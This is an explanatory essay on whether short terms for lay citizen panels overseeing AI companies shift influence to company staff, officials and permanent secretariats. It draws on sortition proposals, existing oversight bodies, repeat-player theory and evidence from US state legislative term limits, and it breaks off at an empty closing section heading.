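# Does frequent rotation of lay AI oversight panels transfer power to insiders?

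## What is a lay AI oversight panel, and who are the insiders?

A lay AI oversight panel is a group of members of the public, most of them with no special knowledge of AI, who review or help decide how companies build and release advanced AI systems. Members usually serve for a limited time before others replace them. Political theorists, lawyers and campaigners have proposed several designs since 2023, many of them in 2026, as the heads of the leading AI companies began to say publicly that development might be moving too fast.

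The case for such panels starts from who makes the decisions now. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials settle high-stakes questions in private meetings without political accountability, and cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. A panel would bring members of the public into those meetings. Their influence may depend on how long they serve, because the executives and officials do this work for a living and will still be there after the panel members leave.

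Whether someone is a layperson depends on the subject, so a nurse or a tax lawyer counts as a lay member of a panel on AI, but a machine-learning researcher does not. Boards of eminent jurists and former ministers are harder to classify. Few of their members know much about machine learning, but they are not a cross-section of the public either, which makes these boards closer to expert bodies than to lay panels.

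### Lottery and rotation

Most designs choose panel members by sortition, a lottery that is usually adjusted so that the group matches the population. Sortition normally comes with deliberation, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines as reasoned debate among citizens on matters of common concern. Researchers call a temporary assembly that combines the two a mini-public. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are both mini-publics, and DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them, counts more than 1,000 worldwide.

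Taiwan held an assembly about AI in 2024. Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, has described how it worked. The organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what should be done about fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes. From those who answered, they formed a group of 447 people that statistically matched the wider population, and seated them at tables of ten. AI software only facilitated the discussion, and participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could advance. The assembly dealt only with deepfake advertisements.

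Rotation means replacing members on a fixed schedule, regardless of their performance. A term limit, which is a legal cap on how long a person may hold an office, produces rotation if the cap is low enough. Short terms alone may not, because someone could serve ten one-year terms in a row. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* lists rotation as an advantage of sortition because it gives different people a turn at the responsibility and privilege of deciding. A one-off assembly like Taiwan's is the extreme case, since all its members leave on the same day and nobody replaces them.

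That does little harm if the job is to say what a society values. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay of August 2026, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to settling what people care about and how much risk they will accept for it. Its example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policy proposals. Such work seldom requires members to diagnose a technical incident, so they can work slowly. Overseeing a company is different, because somebody has to find out what it did, compare that with what it had promised, press for an explanation where the two differ, and repeat the process the following year.

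### Who stays when the members leave

Insiders are the people who remain while panel members come and go. The word doesn't imply wrongdoing; a conscientious civil servant with twenty years in the same office is an insider. Three groups of insiders matter for an AI panel, and they have different interests.

The insiders are company staff, who know the models, the tests and the history of the company's commitments, and who hold most of the documents. Even a body that a company creates to oversee itself depends on them for information. Under the terms described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees who help govern Anthropic, the developer of Claude, can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect confidential customer information. Insiders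 stand to benefit from capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the people it oversees.

Officials and regular experts are another group of insiders. Officials convene a panel, brief it and decide what becomes of its recommendations. Experts advise it, often the same few year after year. Both can be very influential even with no stake in the company, as a case in Michigan shows. Voters there amended the state constitution in 2018 to have an Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission draw electoral districts. Its members are chosen through three rounds of random draws. The amendment bars political insiders from serving and guarantees the commission funding and independent counsel. Bagenstos (2026), in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, judges the commission's first round of mapmaking an overall success because most commissioners were genuine outsiders and the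 maps scored exceptionally well on partisan fairness.

But a three-judge federal court struck down several Detroit-area legislative districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders, and Bagenstos traces the mistake to the commission's voting-rights experts. They wrongly told the commissioners to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35 and 45 per cent. The commissioners deferred to them almost entirely, despite their own judgment and loud objections from Detroit residents. They had hired only one outside voting-rights lawyer and treated their general counsel as the enforcer of that lawyer's advice, so they had no second opinion. Advocates of sortition often say that experts should be "on tap, not on top". Bagenstos, who helped to draft the 2018 amendment, thinks this slogan avoids the problem, and he doubts that better technical training alone would solve it.

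Rotation cannot have caused the trouble in Michigan. This was the commission's first cycle, so no experienced members had left, and the commissioners themselves hired the lawyer who steered them. Inexperience may well have contributed, since every commissioner was new. Turnover does not explain every instance of deference, because a panel whose members never changed would still face advisers who know more than it does.

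The insiders whom proposals most often overlook are the panel's own secretariat, the permanent paid staff who prepare its work and keep its records. They decide what goes into the briefing papers and in what order, they draft the minutes, and after a few rotations they may be the only people who remember why the panel decided as it did. A secretariat formally works for the members, but it can exist before there are any. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, already has an interim secretariat, the organisation Connected by Data, while it is still looking for partners to organise assemblies.

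### What the proposals specify

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) brought the case for governing AI by lottery to general readers in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, published in Fortune magazine that June. They placed it in a worldwide tradition of participation that includes Swiss open-air assemblies and New England town meetings. Those meetings are traditionally open to every voter, so they have no fixed terms and offer little guidance on how long a panel member should serve.

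Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has since produced two further plans. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Audrey Tang and published in September, addresses the race between companies to build the most capable models. Each company fears that if it slows down its rivals will not, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang liken the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a poorer but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only on losing faith in the others. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best to defect whatever the others do. On their account, the players need assurance, which takes both verification and a witness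 whom every party believes.

Outside evaluators, to whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September, could supply the verification. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot be the witness, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds against which they judge, so a rival company or government has no reason to trust their word. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers neither to the companies nor to any national government. Their argument depends on whether Washington and Beijing would believe such an assembly when they do not believe evaluators. The assembly would also need a strong institutional memory, meaning what a body still knows about its past decisions, promises and disputes after members leave, because a witness to the pace of development has to know what the pace was before.

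The other plan appeared a month earlier. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes to write a global constitution for AI in three tiers:

- a consultation in which AI models gather and combine the views of hundreds of millions of people, with an interim draft within months;
- an online deliberation in which participants talk to one another while AI systems facilitate;
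- local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feeding a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The resulting document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. She expects states that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and chip-supply arrangements. The plan does not specify term lengths or staffing for any tier, but company staff would have a large role because the first tier runs on their models and platforms. Landemore acknowledges this problem and cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that the models often showed more extreme values than the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. Using several models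 in dialogue would leave a record of disagreements for others to check, but a few companies would still control all the models. Landemore looks to the United Nations for the final assembly so that the process does not end up belonging to the technology companies that began it.

Frazier (2026), who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, outlines a People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A constitution here is a document that sets out the values and rules a company trains its model to follow. A lottery would pick 100 people from across the United States for two-year terms. Before taking office, they would spend three months learning the fundamentals of AI and the current thinking on constitutions. They would then choose three constitutions but not draft any. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public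 who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidates. A company could ignore the outcome, but it would then be ineligible for federal contracts that require a model to follow one of the three.

Frazier mentions neither staff of the Council's own nor staggered terms, which end at different times so that only part of a body changes at once. All 100 members would apparently leave together, since Frazier writes of later Councils keeping or amending what the prior Council chose. Much of what a secretariat might do falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models. CAISI would probably lead in compiling and vetting the training material. It would also analyse the submissions for gaps and risks, and test how models trained on each constitution behave. If a constitution became inadequate as AI advanced, CAISI could recall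 the Council and suggest amendments.

Frazier says CAISI would not do the selecting, and presents the scheme as a sketch whose details may hide fatal flaws. But the officials who taught the members would also frame their options and keep the running record of results. Industry experts would help write the course for Council members, who would then judge documents from those experts' employers. A constitution would last two years, the same as a member's term, so the members who chose it would probably have left by the time anyone had to decide whether it had worked.

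Other schemes are looser. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel citizen juries on AI, with an open ledger of their hearings that later jurors could at least read. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a global assembly was already taking shape, with climate as its first subject.

### The bodies that already exist

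Four existing or legally established bodies come closest to these proposals. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to rule on disputed decisions about users' posts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust selects members of the company's board of directors and advises its leadership. The European Union's AI Act provides for an advisory forum, which advises the European Commission, and a scientific panel. The panel supports enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models and can alert the Commission's AI Office to a risk. The terms below come from the Oversight Board's 2019 charter, the Trust's arrangements as published in 2023, the 2024 AI Act and the Commission's 2025 regulation on the scientific panel.

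| Body | Who sits on it | Length of term | Can members stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board (Meta) | Lawyers, former policymakers, civil-society figures | Three years | Yes, up to three terms |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Specialists in AI safety, national security and other fields | One year | Yes, by re-election |
| Advisory forum (EU) | Representatives of industry, civil society and academia | Two years | Yes, by an extension of no more than four years |
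| Scientific panel (EU) | Independent AI experts | Two years | Yes, the term is renewable |

None of the four picks its members by lot, and all are bodies of experts or organised interests. Frazier criticises the Oversight Board for this, describing it as an elite group without a direct connection to the platform's users. Unlike the People's AI Constitution Council, the Oversight Board has a permanent staff with its own director, and its *How We Are Governed* lists the director alongside the trustees.

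The Trust has the shortest terms in the table, but short terms may have little to do with rotation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, its terms last one year so that trustees frequently reassess one another. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The founding trustees Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson stayed long enough to help appoint two directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, as Anthropic noted when the trustees stepped down. Those appointments came a year apart. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, who need less time to learn the job than a layperson chosen by lottery would.

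As of December 2026, no standing, rotating lay panel appears to oversee a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models. Companies have consulted the public several times, but each time the participants dispersed afterwards while the company's staff stayed. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with about 1,000 Americans to draw up principles for a model, and OpenAI paid ten teams to prototype ways of collecting public input. Meta held a forum on harassment in virtual reality in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, and two more on generative AI with over 1,000 participants each. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, describes Meta's forums as one-off pilots and in August 2026 was still urging Meta to turn them into a standing institution.

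The evidence on rotation therefore has to come from bodies that resemble an AI panel in some respects: US state legislatures with term limits, citizens' assemblies, lay watchdogs over other industries, and company auditors. It bears on two separate questions. The first is whether short terms weaken the panel. Newcomers may ask poorer questions and miss a broken promise, or their independence may make up for it. The second is who gains if the panel does lose strength. Suppose a company gives a new member an evasive answer about a safety test. If nobody on the panel's side notices, the company gains. If the secretariat notices and tells the member what to ask next, the company gains nothing, but the member now depends on an employee who wasn't chosen by lottery and won't be rotated out.

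## How could short terms shift power to people who stay?

Rotation could move power to insiders in four steps, and the argument fails if any one of them doesn't happen. Members leave at the end of their terms. They take with them their knowledge of the company and of the panel's past decisions. Their successors, who lack that knowledge, ask insiders what matters. By answering, the insiders choose the agenda, the evidence and the framing.

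### What has to be true at each step

Short terms can shift power to people who stay only if they make panel members leave sooner than they otherwise would. Renewable terms, like those of Anthropic's trustees, may not make members leave, and people also resign, move away and fall ill on panels with no fixed terms.

Short terms can shift power to people who stay only if departing members take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down in a usable form. Suppose a company tells a panel in March that it will repeat a failed safety test before its next release. If the promise is listed with its date in a public register, members who arrive in January can look it up and ask what happened. If the company only mentioned it in a meeting, the panel loses track of it once the people who heard it leave. But records only help so much, because a newcomer with several thousand pages to read needs to know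 what to look for, and the person who knows is often the employee who filed them.

For short terms to shift power to people who stay, newcomers must also have no one else to ask. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, expect legislators chosen by lot to know very little about most policy areas, and so to rely heavily on civil servants or lobbying firms for information about existing laws and their effects. A panel that could question rival experts, outside evaluators and its own former members would depend less on any one of them. Landa and Pevnick doubt that training solves the problem, because no course will make newcomers the equals of career officials, and somebody has to run the course and decide what belongs in it. Frazier's plan is open to this objection, since a government office would probably vet the members' training.

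Insiders also need discretion over what the panel sees. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, divide agenda setting into collecting ideas, filtering them and managing the agreed agenda. Mini-publics seldom do any of this, because they work on problems that others have chosen and usually framed. A company that must answer the same list of questions every quarter has less room to steer a panel than one that suggests topics for the next meeting.

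Finally, the insiders' choices have to differ from those experienced members would have made. If a secretary puts the same items at the top of the agenda as a five-year veteran would have, the newcomers depend on the secretary but the outcome is unchanged. Insiders may also disagree with each other. A company's policy team and the panel's own staff will often want different things on the agenda, and a newcomer who listens to both may do quite well.

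Landa and Pevnick describe another route that doesn't require ignorance. Officials who dislike a policy can delay carrying it out, knowing that a new group will soon replace the one that asked for it. A company could similarly delay an awkward request for documents until the members who cared about it had left. This would work if their successors had other priorities.

Experienced officials can also depend on insiders. Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* describes what researchers call information capture, in which professional bureaucrats who must get their information from an industry end up favouring it by default. Rotation can therefore explain only the extra dependence that comes from being new. A fair test would compare a short-term panel with a longer-serving one that faces the same insiders.

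### Repeat players and one-shotters

A well-known account of why people who stay tend to beat people who pass through comes from the study of courts. In *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead*, Marc Galanter (1974) proposed studying litigation by looking at who the parties were and how often they came to court before looking at the rules. He distinguished repeat players, such as a finance company that sues debtors every week, who take part in many similar cases, from one-shotters, such as the debtors, who rarely go to court.

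Repeat players have several advantages on this account. They can structure the transaction beforehand, such as by writing the contract that a court will later interpret. They already have expertise and need few new resources to start each case. They know the court's staff informally. Their threats and promises in bargaining are credible because they will be back. They can also play for the rules, which means caring about how a case will affect later ones as well as about winning it. A repeat player might settle a case that looks likely to set an awkward precedent and fight one that looks likely to set a useful precedent. A one-shotter has only one case and little reason to sacrifice it for future litigants.

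A year later, Galanter's *Afterword* compared these expectations with the few available figures, treating organisations as rough stand-ins for repeat players and individuals for one-shotters. The fullest data came from a study of civil courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Businesses and government bodies won complete victories in 65% of the cases they brought against individuals, while individuals did so in only 20% of the cases they brought against businesses or government. Organisations also sued individuals far more often than individuals sued them, so for every 100 cases filed, 26 ended in complete victory for an organisation over an individual and about three for an individual over an organisation.

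The figures fit the theory, but Galanter conceded he had no direct evidence that the advantages had caused the pattern. Organisations might have done better because they brought different kinds of cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because they did better in almost every heavily litigated category, but they may still have picked stronger claims within each category. The advantages may also depend on the country. *Do Repeat Players Behave Differently in Russia?* adapted the concept to 328 Russian enterprises and found that the repeat players among them were very different from the ones Galanter described.

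An AI company facing a rotating panel looks like a repeat player, because its staff would deal with one group of members after another, each serving a single term. The company could draft the reporting template before the first meeting, get to know the secretariat, and concede a small disclosure to avoid a general rule about disclosures. Members near the end of their terms might accept that trade because they would get the document now and their successors would have to deal with the missing rule.

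Panel members resemble jurors more than litigants in one respect, which weakens the comparison: they have no claim of their own to lose. Courts deliberately use jurors for a single case. But jurors hear from two opposing sides, while a panel may hear mostly from the company.

A panel can also be a repeat player even if none of its members is. If its rules, records, staff and unfinished requests carry over from one group to the next, it keeps many of the advantages that Galanter listed. Rotation turns it into a series of one-shotters only when little carries over. Continuity between terms therefore deserves more attention than their length, and the secretariat usually maintains that continuity.

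### How much of a term is left after learning

A rough measure shows how much experience rotation costs. Let T be the length of a term in months and L the learning period, meaning the time a new member needs before being able to question insiders competently. A member then spends T − L months past the learning period, and the share of the term spent past it is

(T − L) / T = 1 − L/T.

If members need six months to learn the role, a 12-month term leaves half their service for competent questioning, an 18-month term leaves 67%, and an eight-year term leaves 94%. Six months is only an illustration, so the table also gives results for other learning times.

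| Length of term (T) | Learning takes 1 month | Learning takes 6 months | Learning takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| 18 months | 94% | 67% | 33% |
| 24 months | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| 36 months | 97% | 83% | 67% |
| 8 years | 99% | 94% | 88% |

The gains from longer terms shrink quickly. With a six-month learning period, lengthening a term from 12 to 18 months raises the share of service that members spend past the learning period by 17 percentage points, and lengthening it by another six and a half years adds only 27 more. For that share to reach at least 80%, the term must be at least five times as long as the learning period, or 30 months in this case. Because the share depends only on the ratio of the learning period to the term, halving the learning period raises it as much as doubling the term.

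Training members before they take office also raises the share of the term left after they learn the job. In Frazier's plan, members study for three months before a two-year term begins. If learning took six months in all, 88% of the term would be left once they finished, compared with 75% if they did all their learning on the job.

The measure rests on assumptions that are only roughly true. It treats members as useless until the learning period ends and fully competent afterwards, although a newcomer can often say on the first day that a risk seems unacceptable. It gives everyone the same L. It assumes that what members learn stays current, which is doubtful in AI, where someone who has learned how companies test one generation of models may have to learn again for the next. It also assumes that L doesn't depend on T, but people who expect to stay for years may study harder than people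 who expect to leave soon. L is measured in calendar months, so it will probably be much longer for a panel that meets one weekend a month than for one that sits full-time.

The formula also leaves out institutional memory, which is different from competence. Without reappointments, no member can remember anything older than T. On a panel with 12-month terms, every member might be well past the learning period and still have no first-hand knowledge of a promise made two years earlier. The formula doesn't cover whether members stay independent as they gain experience, or what insiders do while members are still learning.

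### The dispute over rule by lottery

Political theorists have argued about the same trade-off on a larger scale, in debating whether people chosen by lot should make laws. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers, has defended the most complete proposal, which he calls lottocracy. Guerrero argues that ignorant voters can't tell whether their elected representatives are solving problems, which lets wealthy interests capture the representatives. He would replace a general legislature with single-issue bodies whose members are chosen by lottery. *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, sets out the argument that someone with a single subject and no campaign has more time to learn than an elected politician, who has to cover every subject while travelling, claiming credit and raising money.

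Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, describes Guerrero's current design in a review for the Boston Review. Twenty bodies of 450 members would each take one area, such as water quality. Members would serve three years, with 150 leaving and 150 joining every year. Advocacy groups and citizens' groups would put forward proposals, but only the 300 members in their second or third year would choose among them. An assembly of veteran members would oversee the choice of experts and advocates who address the rest. In effect, members would have one year to learn before spending two years helping to set the agenda, and veterans would do a job that might otherwise fall to staff.

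Kolodny accepts that anyone can acquire the necessary expertise with enough time and training, but doubts that two or three years is enough. Kolodny notes that more than half of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, and that two years of work might bring them to an eighth-grade level, which is hardly enough to judge experts who disagree on a very complex subject. Under the three-year limit, the body would then lose whatever memory and expertise its members had built up. The experts might also be captured, and an industry that feared regulation could flood the body with proposals to distract it.

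Equality by Lot's *A predictable critique of Guerrero's Lottocracy* (2025) defends sortition against Kolodny's review but admits that Kolodny found a real weakness, Guerrero's assumption that the public can't represent its own interests without proper guidance. A lay panel whose members need more guidance depends more on the people who guide them.

Landa and Pevnick object to lottocracy mainly because of incentives. Elected politicians who want to keep their seats have some reason to please voters. People chosen by lot know they will leave after one term however they behave, so they can do favours for an industry and take a well-paid job afterwards. Longer terms make this worse, because members gain more contacts and information to sell. Shorter terms increase the risk of what Landa and Pevnick call bureaucratic capture, because officials know so much more than the members they serve. On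 this view, designers can reduce one risk only by increasing the other.

Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that their argument is theoretical, since no lottocratic government exists to study. Part of it is also less relevant to AI panels, which would not replace an elected legislature. The likelier alternatives to a panel are appointed experts or no outside oversight, and voters can't remove the people in charge in either case. But the dilemma over term length doesn't depend on elections, and it applies to any body whose members know less than the people around them.

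Owen and Smith think long service is dangerous and favor rapid rotation. They were responding to John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright's proposal for a legislative chamber chosen by lot, with terms of five years, or of two years with the option of renewal. Owen and Smith argue that letting members stay that long and choose their own committees would concentrate power in a few hands, and lobbyists would know exactly whom to court. Elected legislators at least have parties that watch them. Owen and Smith would instead draw a pool of 6,000 people, replace all of them every one to two years, and assign members by lot to assemblies of 150 to 300 that each handle a single issue. The longest citizens' assemblies on complex constitutional questions have needed no more than 25 days of sessions.

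Owen and Smith propose that a central organisation, independent of government, run the assemblies. It would draw the facilitators by lot and appoint an advisory board to oversee the learning materials and expert witnesses. Landa and Pevnick expect the organisation's staff to end up manipulating members, because members serve so briefly. Owen and Smith acknowledge a risk of capture by technocrats but think that random assignment dilutes it. Random assignment should make it hard for an outsider to target particular members or facilitators. But it does much less to limit the influence of the central staff, who would be there for every session and whose choice of advisory board would shape what every assembly heard.

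How much this matters depends largely on the job. Bagg agrees with Landa and Pevnick about legislation, which is so open-ended that even gifted people would need years to form independent views on all of it. Shortening terms without simplifying the task would only make members more dependent on facilitators. But Bagg thinks oversight can be far narrower, and that people could learn it in "days, rather than years". Bagg's proposed citizen oversight juries would sit for a few days or weeks and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a private company over a defined public interest. Opposing advocates would supply the information, so members would not have to rely on a supposedly neutral adviser. A jury that spent the first two of its ten days learning the task would have 80% of its service left, compared with 75% for a member with a two-year term and a six-month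 learning period.

Part of an AI panel's work fits this model. Two sides could argue before people who had never met about whether a company ran a test it had promised, because that question is narrow. Whether the company should have promised a different test is a much broader question. Bagg's juries also depend on an accuser who has followed the company long enough to notice something wrong. So the knowledge must still come from people who stay, but they argue openly for one side and an opponent can answer them.

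In *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's book, Greene (2026) argues that the lack of an organised opposition is a further weakness. Greene draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that a deliberative body needed a settled group of dissenters to challenge the prevailing view and prevent a slide into mediocrity. Guerrero's bodies would shelter their members from political competition, so such a group would have no natural place in them. Short terms would probably make this worse on a panel, because dissenters need time to find each other and learn where the official account is weak.

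### What rotation takes away from insiders

Frequent rotation also hurts insiders. Galanter listed informal relations with the people who run an institution among the repeat player's advantages, and these relations take time to build. When panel members leave after a year, a company's lobbyists lose any goodwill they have earned with them and must start over with their replacements.

Ancient Athens took rotation further than any modern proposal. Owen and Smith describe a Council of 500 chosen by lot each year, in which groups of 50 took turns handling the main business for a tenth of the year, with a different member of the group as chair each day. The popular courts drew on a yearly pool of 6,000 and sat for one day at a time. They assigned jurors to courtrooms by lot, so a rich man who wanted to bribe a jury could not know whom to pay.

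Landa and Pevnick would reply that a single term is long enough to earn a job offer. Bagg doesn't think this applies to a jury with a narrow task and a few weeks to do it, because private interests would have little opportunity to corrupt its members. They could still try cash or threats, but the authorities can police those more easily than the gradual influence of career prospects. For terms between a jury's few weeks and a long-serving official's eight years, neither side offers much beyond reasoning. Evidence on whether long service erodes independence has to come from bodies that have tried it.

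Rotation breaks a company's ties with panel members but not with the permanent staff. A policy team that can no longer cultivate members has every reason to cultivate the staff instead. Bagg expects this in a legislature chosen by lot, where facilitators would become very powerful and organised interests would go to extraordinary lengths to win them over.

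## What happened to oversight when US states limited legislators' terms?

The largest trial of forced turnover among overseers took place in US state legislatures. Besides passing laws, a legislature approves the governor's budget and checks whether state agencies carry out its laws as it intended, which political scientists call oversight. In the early 1990s voters in many states capped the number of years a legislator could serve, while the agencies' career staff faced no cap. Other states did not limit legislators' terms, so researchers can compare the two groups.

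### The reform and the turnover it caused

The Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, included a term limit, and presidents have been limited to two terms since 1951. The campaign to limit state legislators' terms came after many states had lengthened legislative sessions, raised pay and hired more staff, which made it possible to be a legislator as a career. In *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, Kousser describes term limits as working against this trend.

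Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, count 21 states that adopted limits for their legislators. In most of them, voters adopted the limits by initiative, a procedure that lets citizens put a law on the ballot by petition. Courts or legislators undid the limits in six states between 1997 and 2003, which left 15. The limits range from six to twelve years and are most often eight years in each chamber. In nine states, a legislator who has reached the limit can run again after sitting out for two or four years.

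Supporters of term limits made much the same case that advocates of rotation make for lay panels. *Testing the Limit* (Butcher, 2020), a dissertation on how legislatures fared over the following two decades, lists their aims. These included breaking the "iron triangle", the settled relationship between legislators, interest groups and agencies, and removing entrenched incumbents such as John Martin, who had been Speaker of Maine's lower house for 19 years. The limits forced Martin out, and voters sent him back one election later.

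Turnover rose sharply in some states. In the 1930s, more than half of the members of an average legislature were new after each election, but by the 1980s fewer than a quarter were. Moncrief, Niemi and Powell (2004), in *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover*, found that term limits stopped this decline in the 1990s. Michigan's law, one of the strictest, set a lifetime cap of six years in the lower house and eight in the upper. In 1998, 60% of its lower house was new, and when the cap took effect in the upper house a few years later, 84% of that chamber was new. Some of these new members replaced people who could have run again but chose not to. Nationwide, term limits had forced out more than 2,200 legislators by 2010.

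Legislatures with term limits kept some of their departing members' experience. In states with caps of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002, so upper houses gained people who already knew the work. A single oversight panel has no second chamber for its departing members to join.

### Who gained, according to the people involved

The broadest evidence comes from a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. In *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) compared the answers from states with and without limits. They found almost no difference in the background or ideology of the people elected. In states with limits, however, governors and the bureaucracy had more influence over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs had less. Members in those states also reported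 paying less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns.

This survey measured what legislators believed and compared states at one moment, so it cannot separate the effect of term limits from older differences between states. For example, governors may already have been stronger in the states that went on to adopt limits, an objection raised in Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, an archived set of student notes on a 2003 version of the paper. The notes give a response rate of 40%, but their host does not vouch for their accuracy.

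For an earlier survey by the same group, Carey, Niemi and Powell questioned nearly 3,000 legislators just as the caps were beginning to take effect. They reported in *Term Limits in State Legislatures* that power already seemed to be moving towards governors and possibly legislative staff. If it moved before most veterans had left, lost experience cannot be the whole explanation. Legislators may lose bargaining strength as soon as everyone knows when they will leave, or the states with caps may have differed from the others from the start.

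Legislators thought agencies had gained influence under term limits, but agency heads gave a different account. *Term-limited legislators use lawmaking to keep a closer hold on policy implementation* (Vakilifathi, 2017) mentions research in which agency heads rated term-limited legislators as more influential in lawmaking than other legislators.

Some of the research also had sponsors with a stake in the result. *A look at term limits* reports that organisations of legislators worked with political scientists on the first comprehensive multi-state study, which concluded that the limits had shifted power towards governors. That conclusion may well be right, but most legislators had reason to welcome it.

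Governors are also an imperfect stand-in for insiders. Nearly three-quarters of states limit governors' terms, usually to two in a row, so a governor may serve no longer than the legislators do. When governors gain influence, their formal powers and large staffs are likelier reasons than long service. Agencies are a closer match for a company's policy team, because career officials can outlast several generations of legislators.

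### Changes to the governor's budget

Records of what legislatures did are less open to bias than opinions, and budgets are well recorded. A governor proposes how much to spend on each programme, and the legislature decides how much of the proposal to change. If it changes less after term limits than before, it has probably become weaker or less interested.

In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser (2004) compared California budgets from before and after term limits, which voters passed in 1990 as Proposition 140. They tracked individual spending items in health care, higher education and business services through two matched pairs of budgets. The 1980–81 and 2000–01 budgets both came from a Democratic governor and a Democratic legislature while spending was growing fast. The 1987–88 and 1997–98 budgets both came from a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature in leaner years.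 For each item they measured the gap between the governor's proposal and the final figure. In 1980, for instance, Governor Jerry Brown proposed about $1.78 million for teaching at a state law college, and the final figure was about $1.98 million. In both pairs, the legislature changed the governor's proposals about half as much after the limits as before.

The matching makes party control and economic growth unlikely explanations. But Proposition 140 also cut the legislature's spending, and its professional, nonpartisan staff groups were cut most. The halving therefore reflects the combined effect of less experienced members and fewer experts to help them. An AI oversight panel could rotate its members quickly and still keep a large staff.

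Thad Kousser and John Straayer studied budgets in several states for a 2007 book on term limits. Niemi and Rulison quote their conclusion that the records show "a significant erosion of legislative independence" in budgeting. In *Legislatures Under Stress*, a 2025 talk to state legislators, Kousser presented budget figures for six states showing the percentage by which legislatures changed governors' requests, but he did not say which study produced them.

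| State | Term limits | Change before limits | Change after limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Colorado | Yes | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Oregon | Yes, later repealed | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Maine | Yes | 26.5% | 19.2% |
| Illinois | No | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| New Mexico | No | 2.1% | 5.1% |

The figure fell in all four states with limits and rose in both states without them, as one would expect if limits weakened legislatures. But the two without limits, Illinois and New Mexico, were changing very little to begin with, while California and Maine had much further to fall. Even afterwards, the four legislatures with limits changed 8.0% on average, against 5.6% in the other two, so some of the convergence might have happened anyway.

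The data behind Kousser's chart also show that the losses varied by subject. The share of the governor's health-care request that California's legislature changed fell from 26.8% to 3.6%, but the share for higher education barely moved, from 9.5% to 9.8%. In Maine, changes to health care rose slightly, while changes to higher education fell from 22.8% to 4.8%. The losses were therefore not always largest in health care, where inexperienced members might be expected to do worst because the budgets are complicated.

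Butcher studied a later period and found no clear loss for legislatures. The dissertation compares governors' proposals with final budgets from 2008 to 2018 in 12 states with limits and five without. Butcher counts a budget that passed almost unchanged as a success for the governor, a cut as a success for the legislature, and an increase as a success for both. Butcher's combined counts show that legislatures cut the governor's total in 29% of budgets (38) in states with limits and 26% in states without. Ohio and Michigan both have limits and give their governors strong formal powers over the budget, but Ohio's legislature cut the governor's total every year, accounting for 11 of the 38 cuts, while Michigan's never did. Butcher concludes that formal powers matter far more than limits, though limits tilt the result slightly towards governors.

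Butcher's explanation is that legislatures adapted after the first shock, and they may have. But budget totals may also be too coarse a measure. If legislators moved $100 million from prisons to colleges, the total would stay the same and Butcher's method would count the budget as a success for the governor. Cain and Kousser had met this problem in California, where a pilot study for their project compared broad programme totals over 20 years and found no clear effect of limits, whereas their item-by-item count found the halving. This doesn't prove that Butcher is wrong about adaptation. Testing that would take an item-by-item count of recent budgets in many states.

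### Time spent watching the agencies

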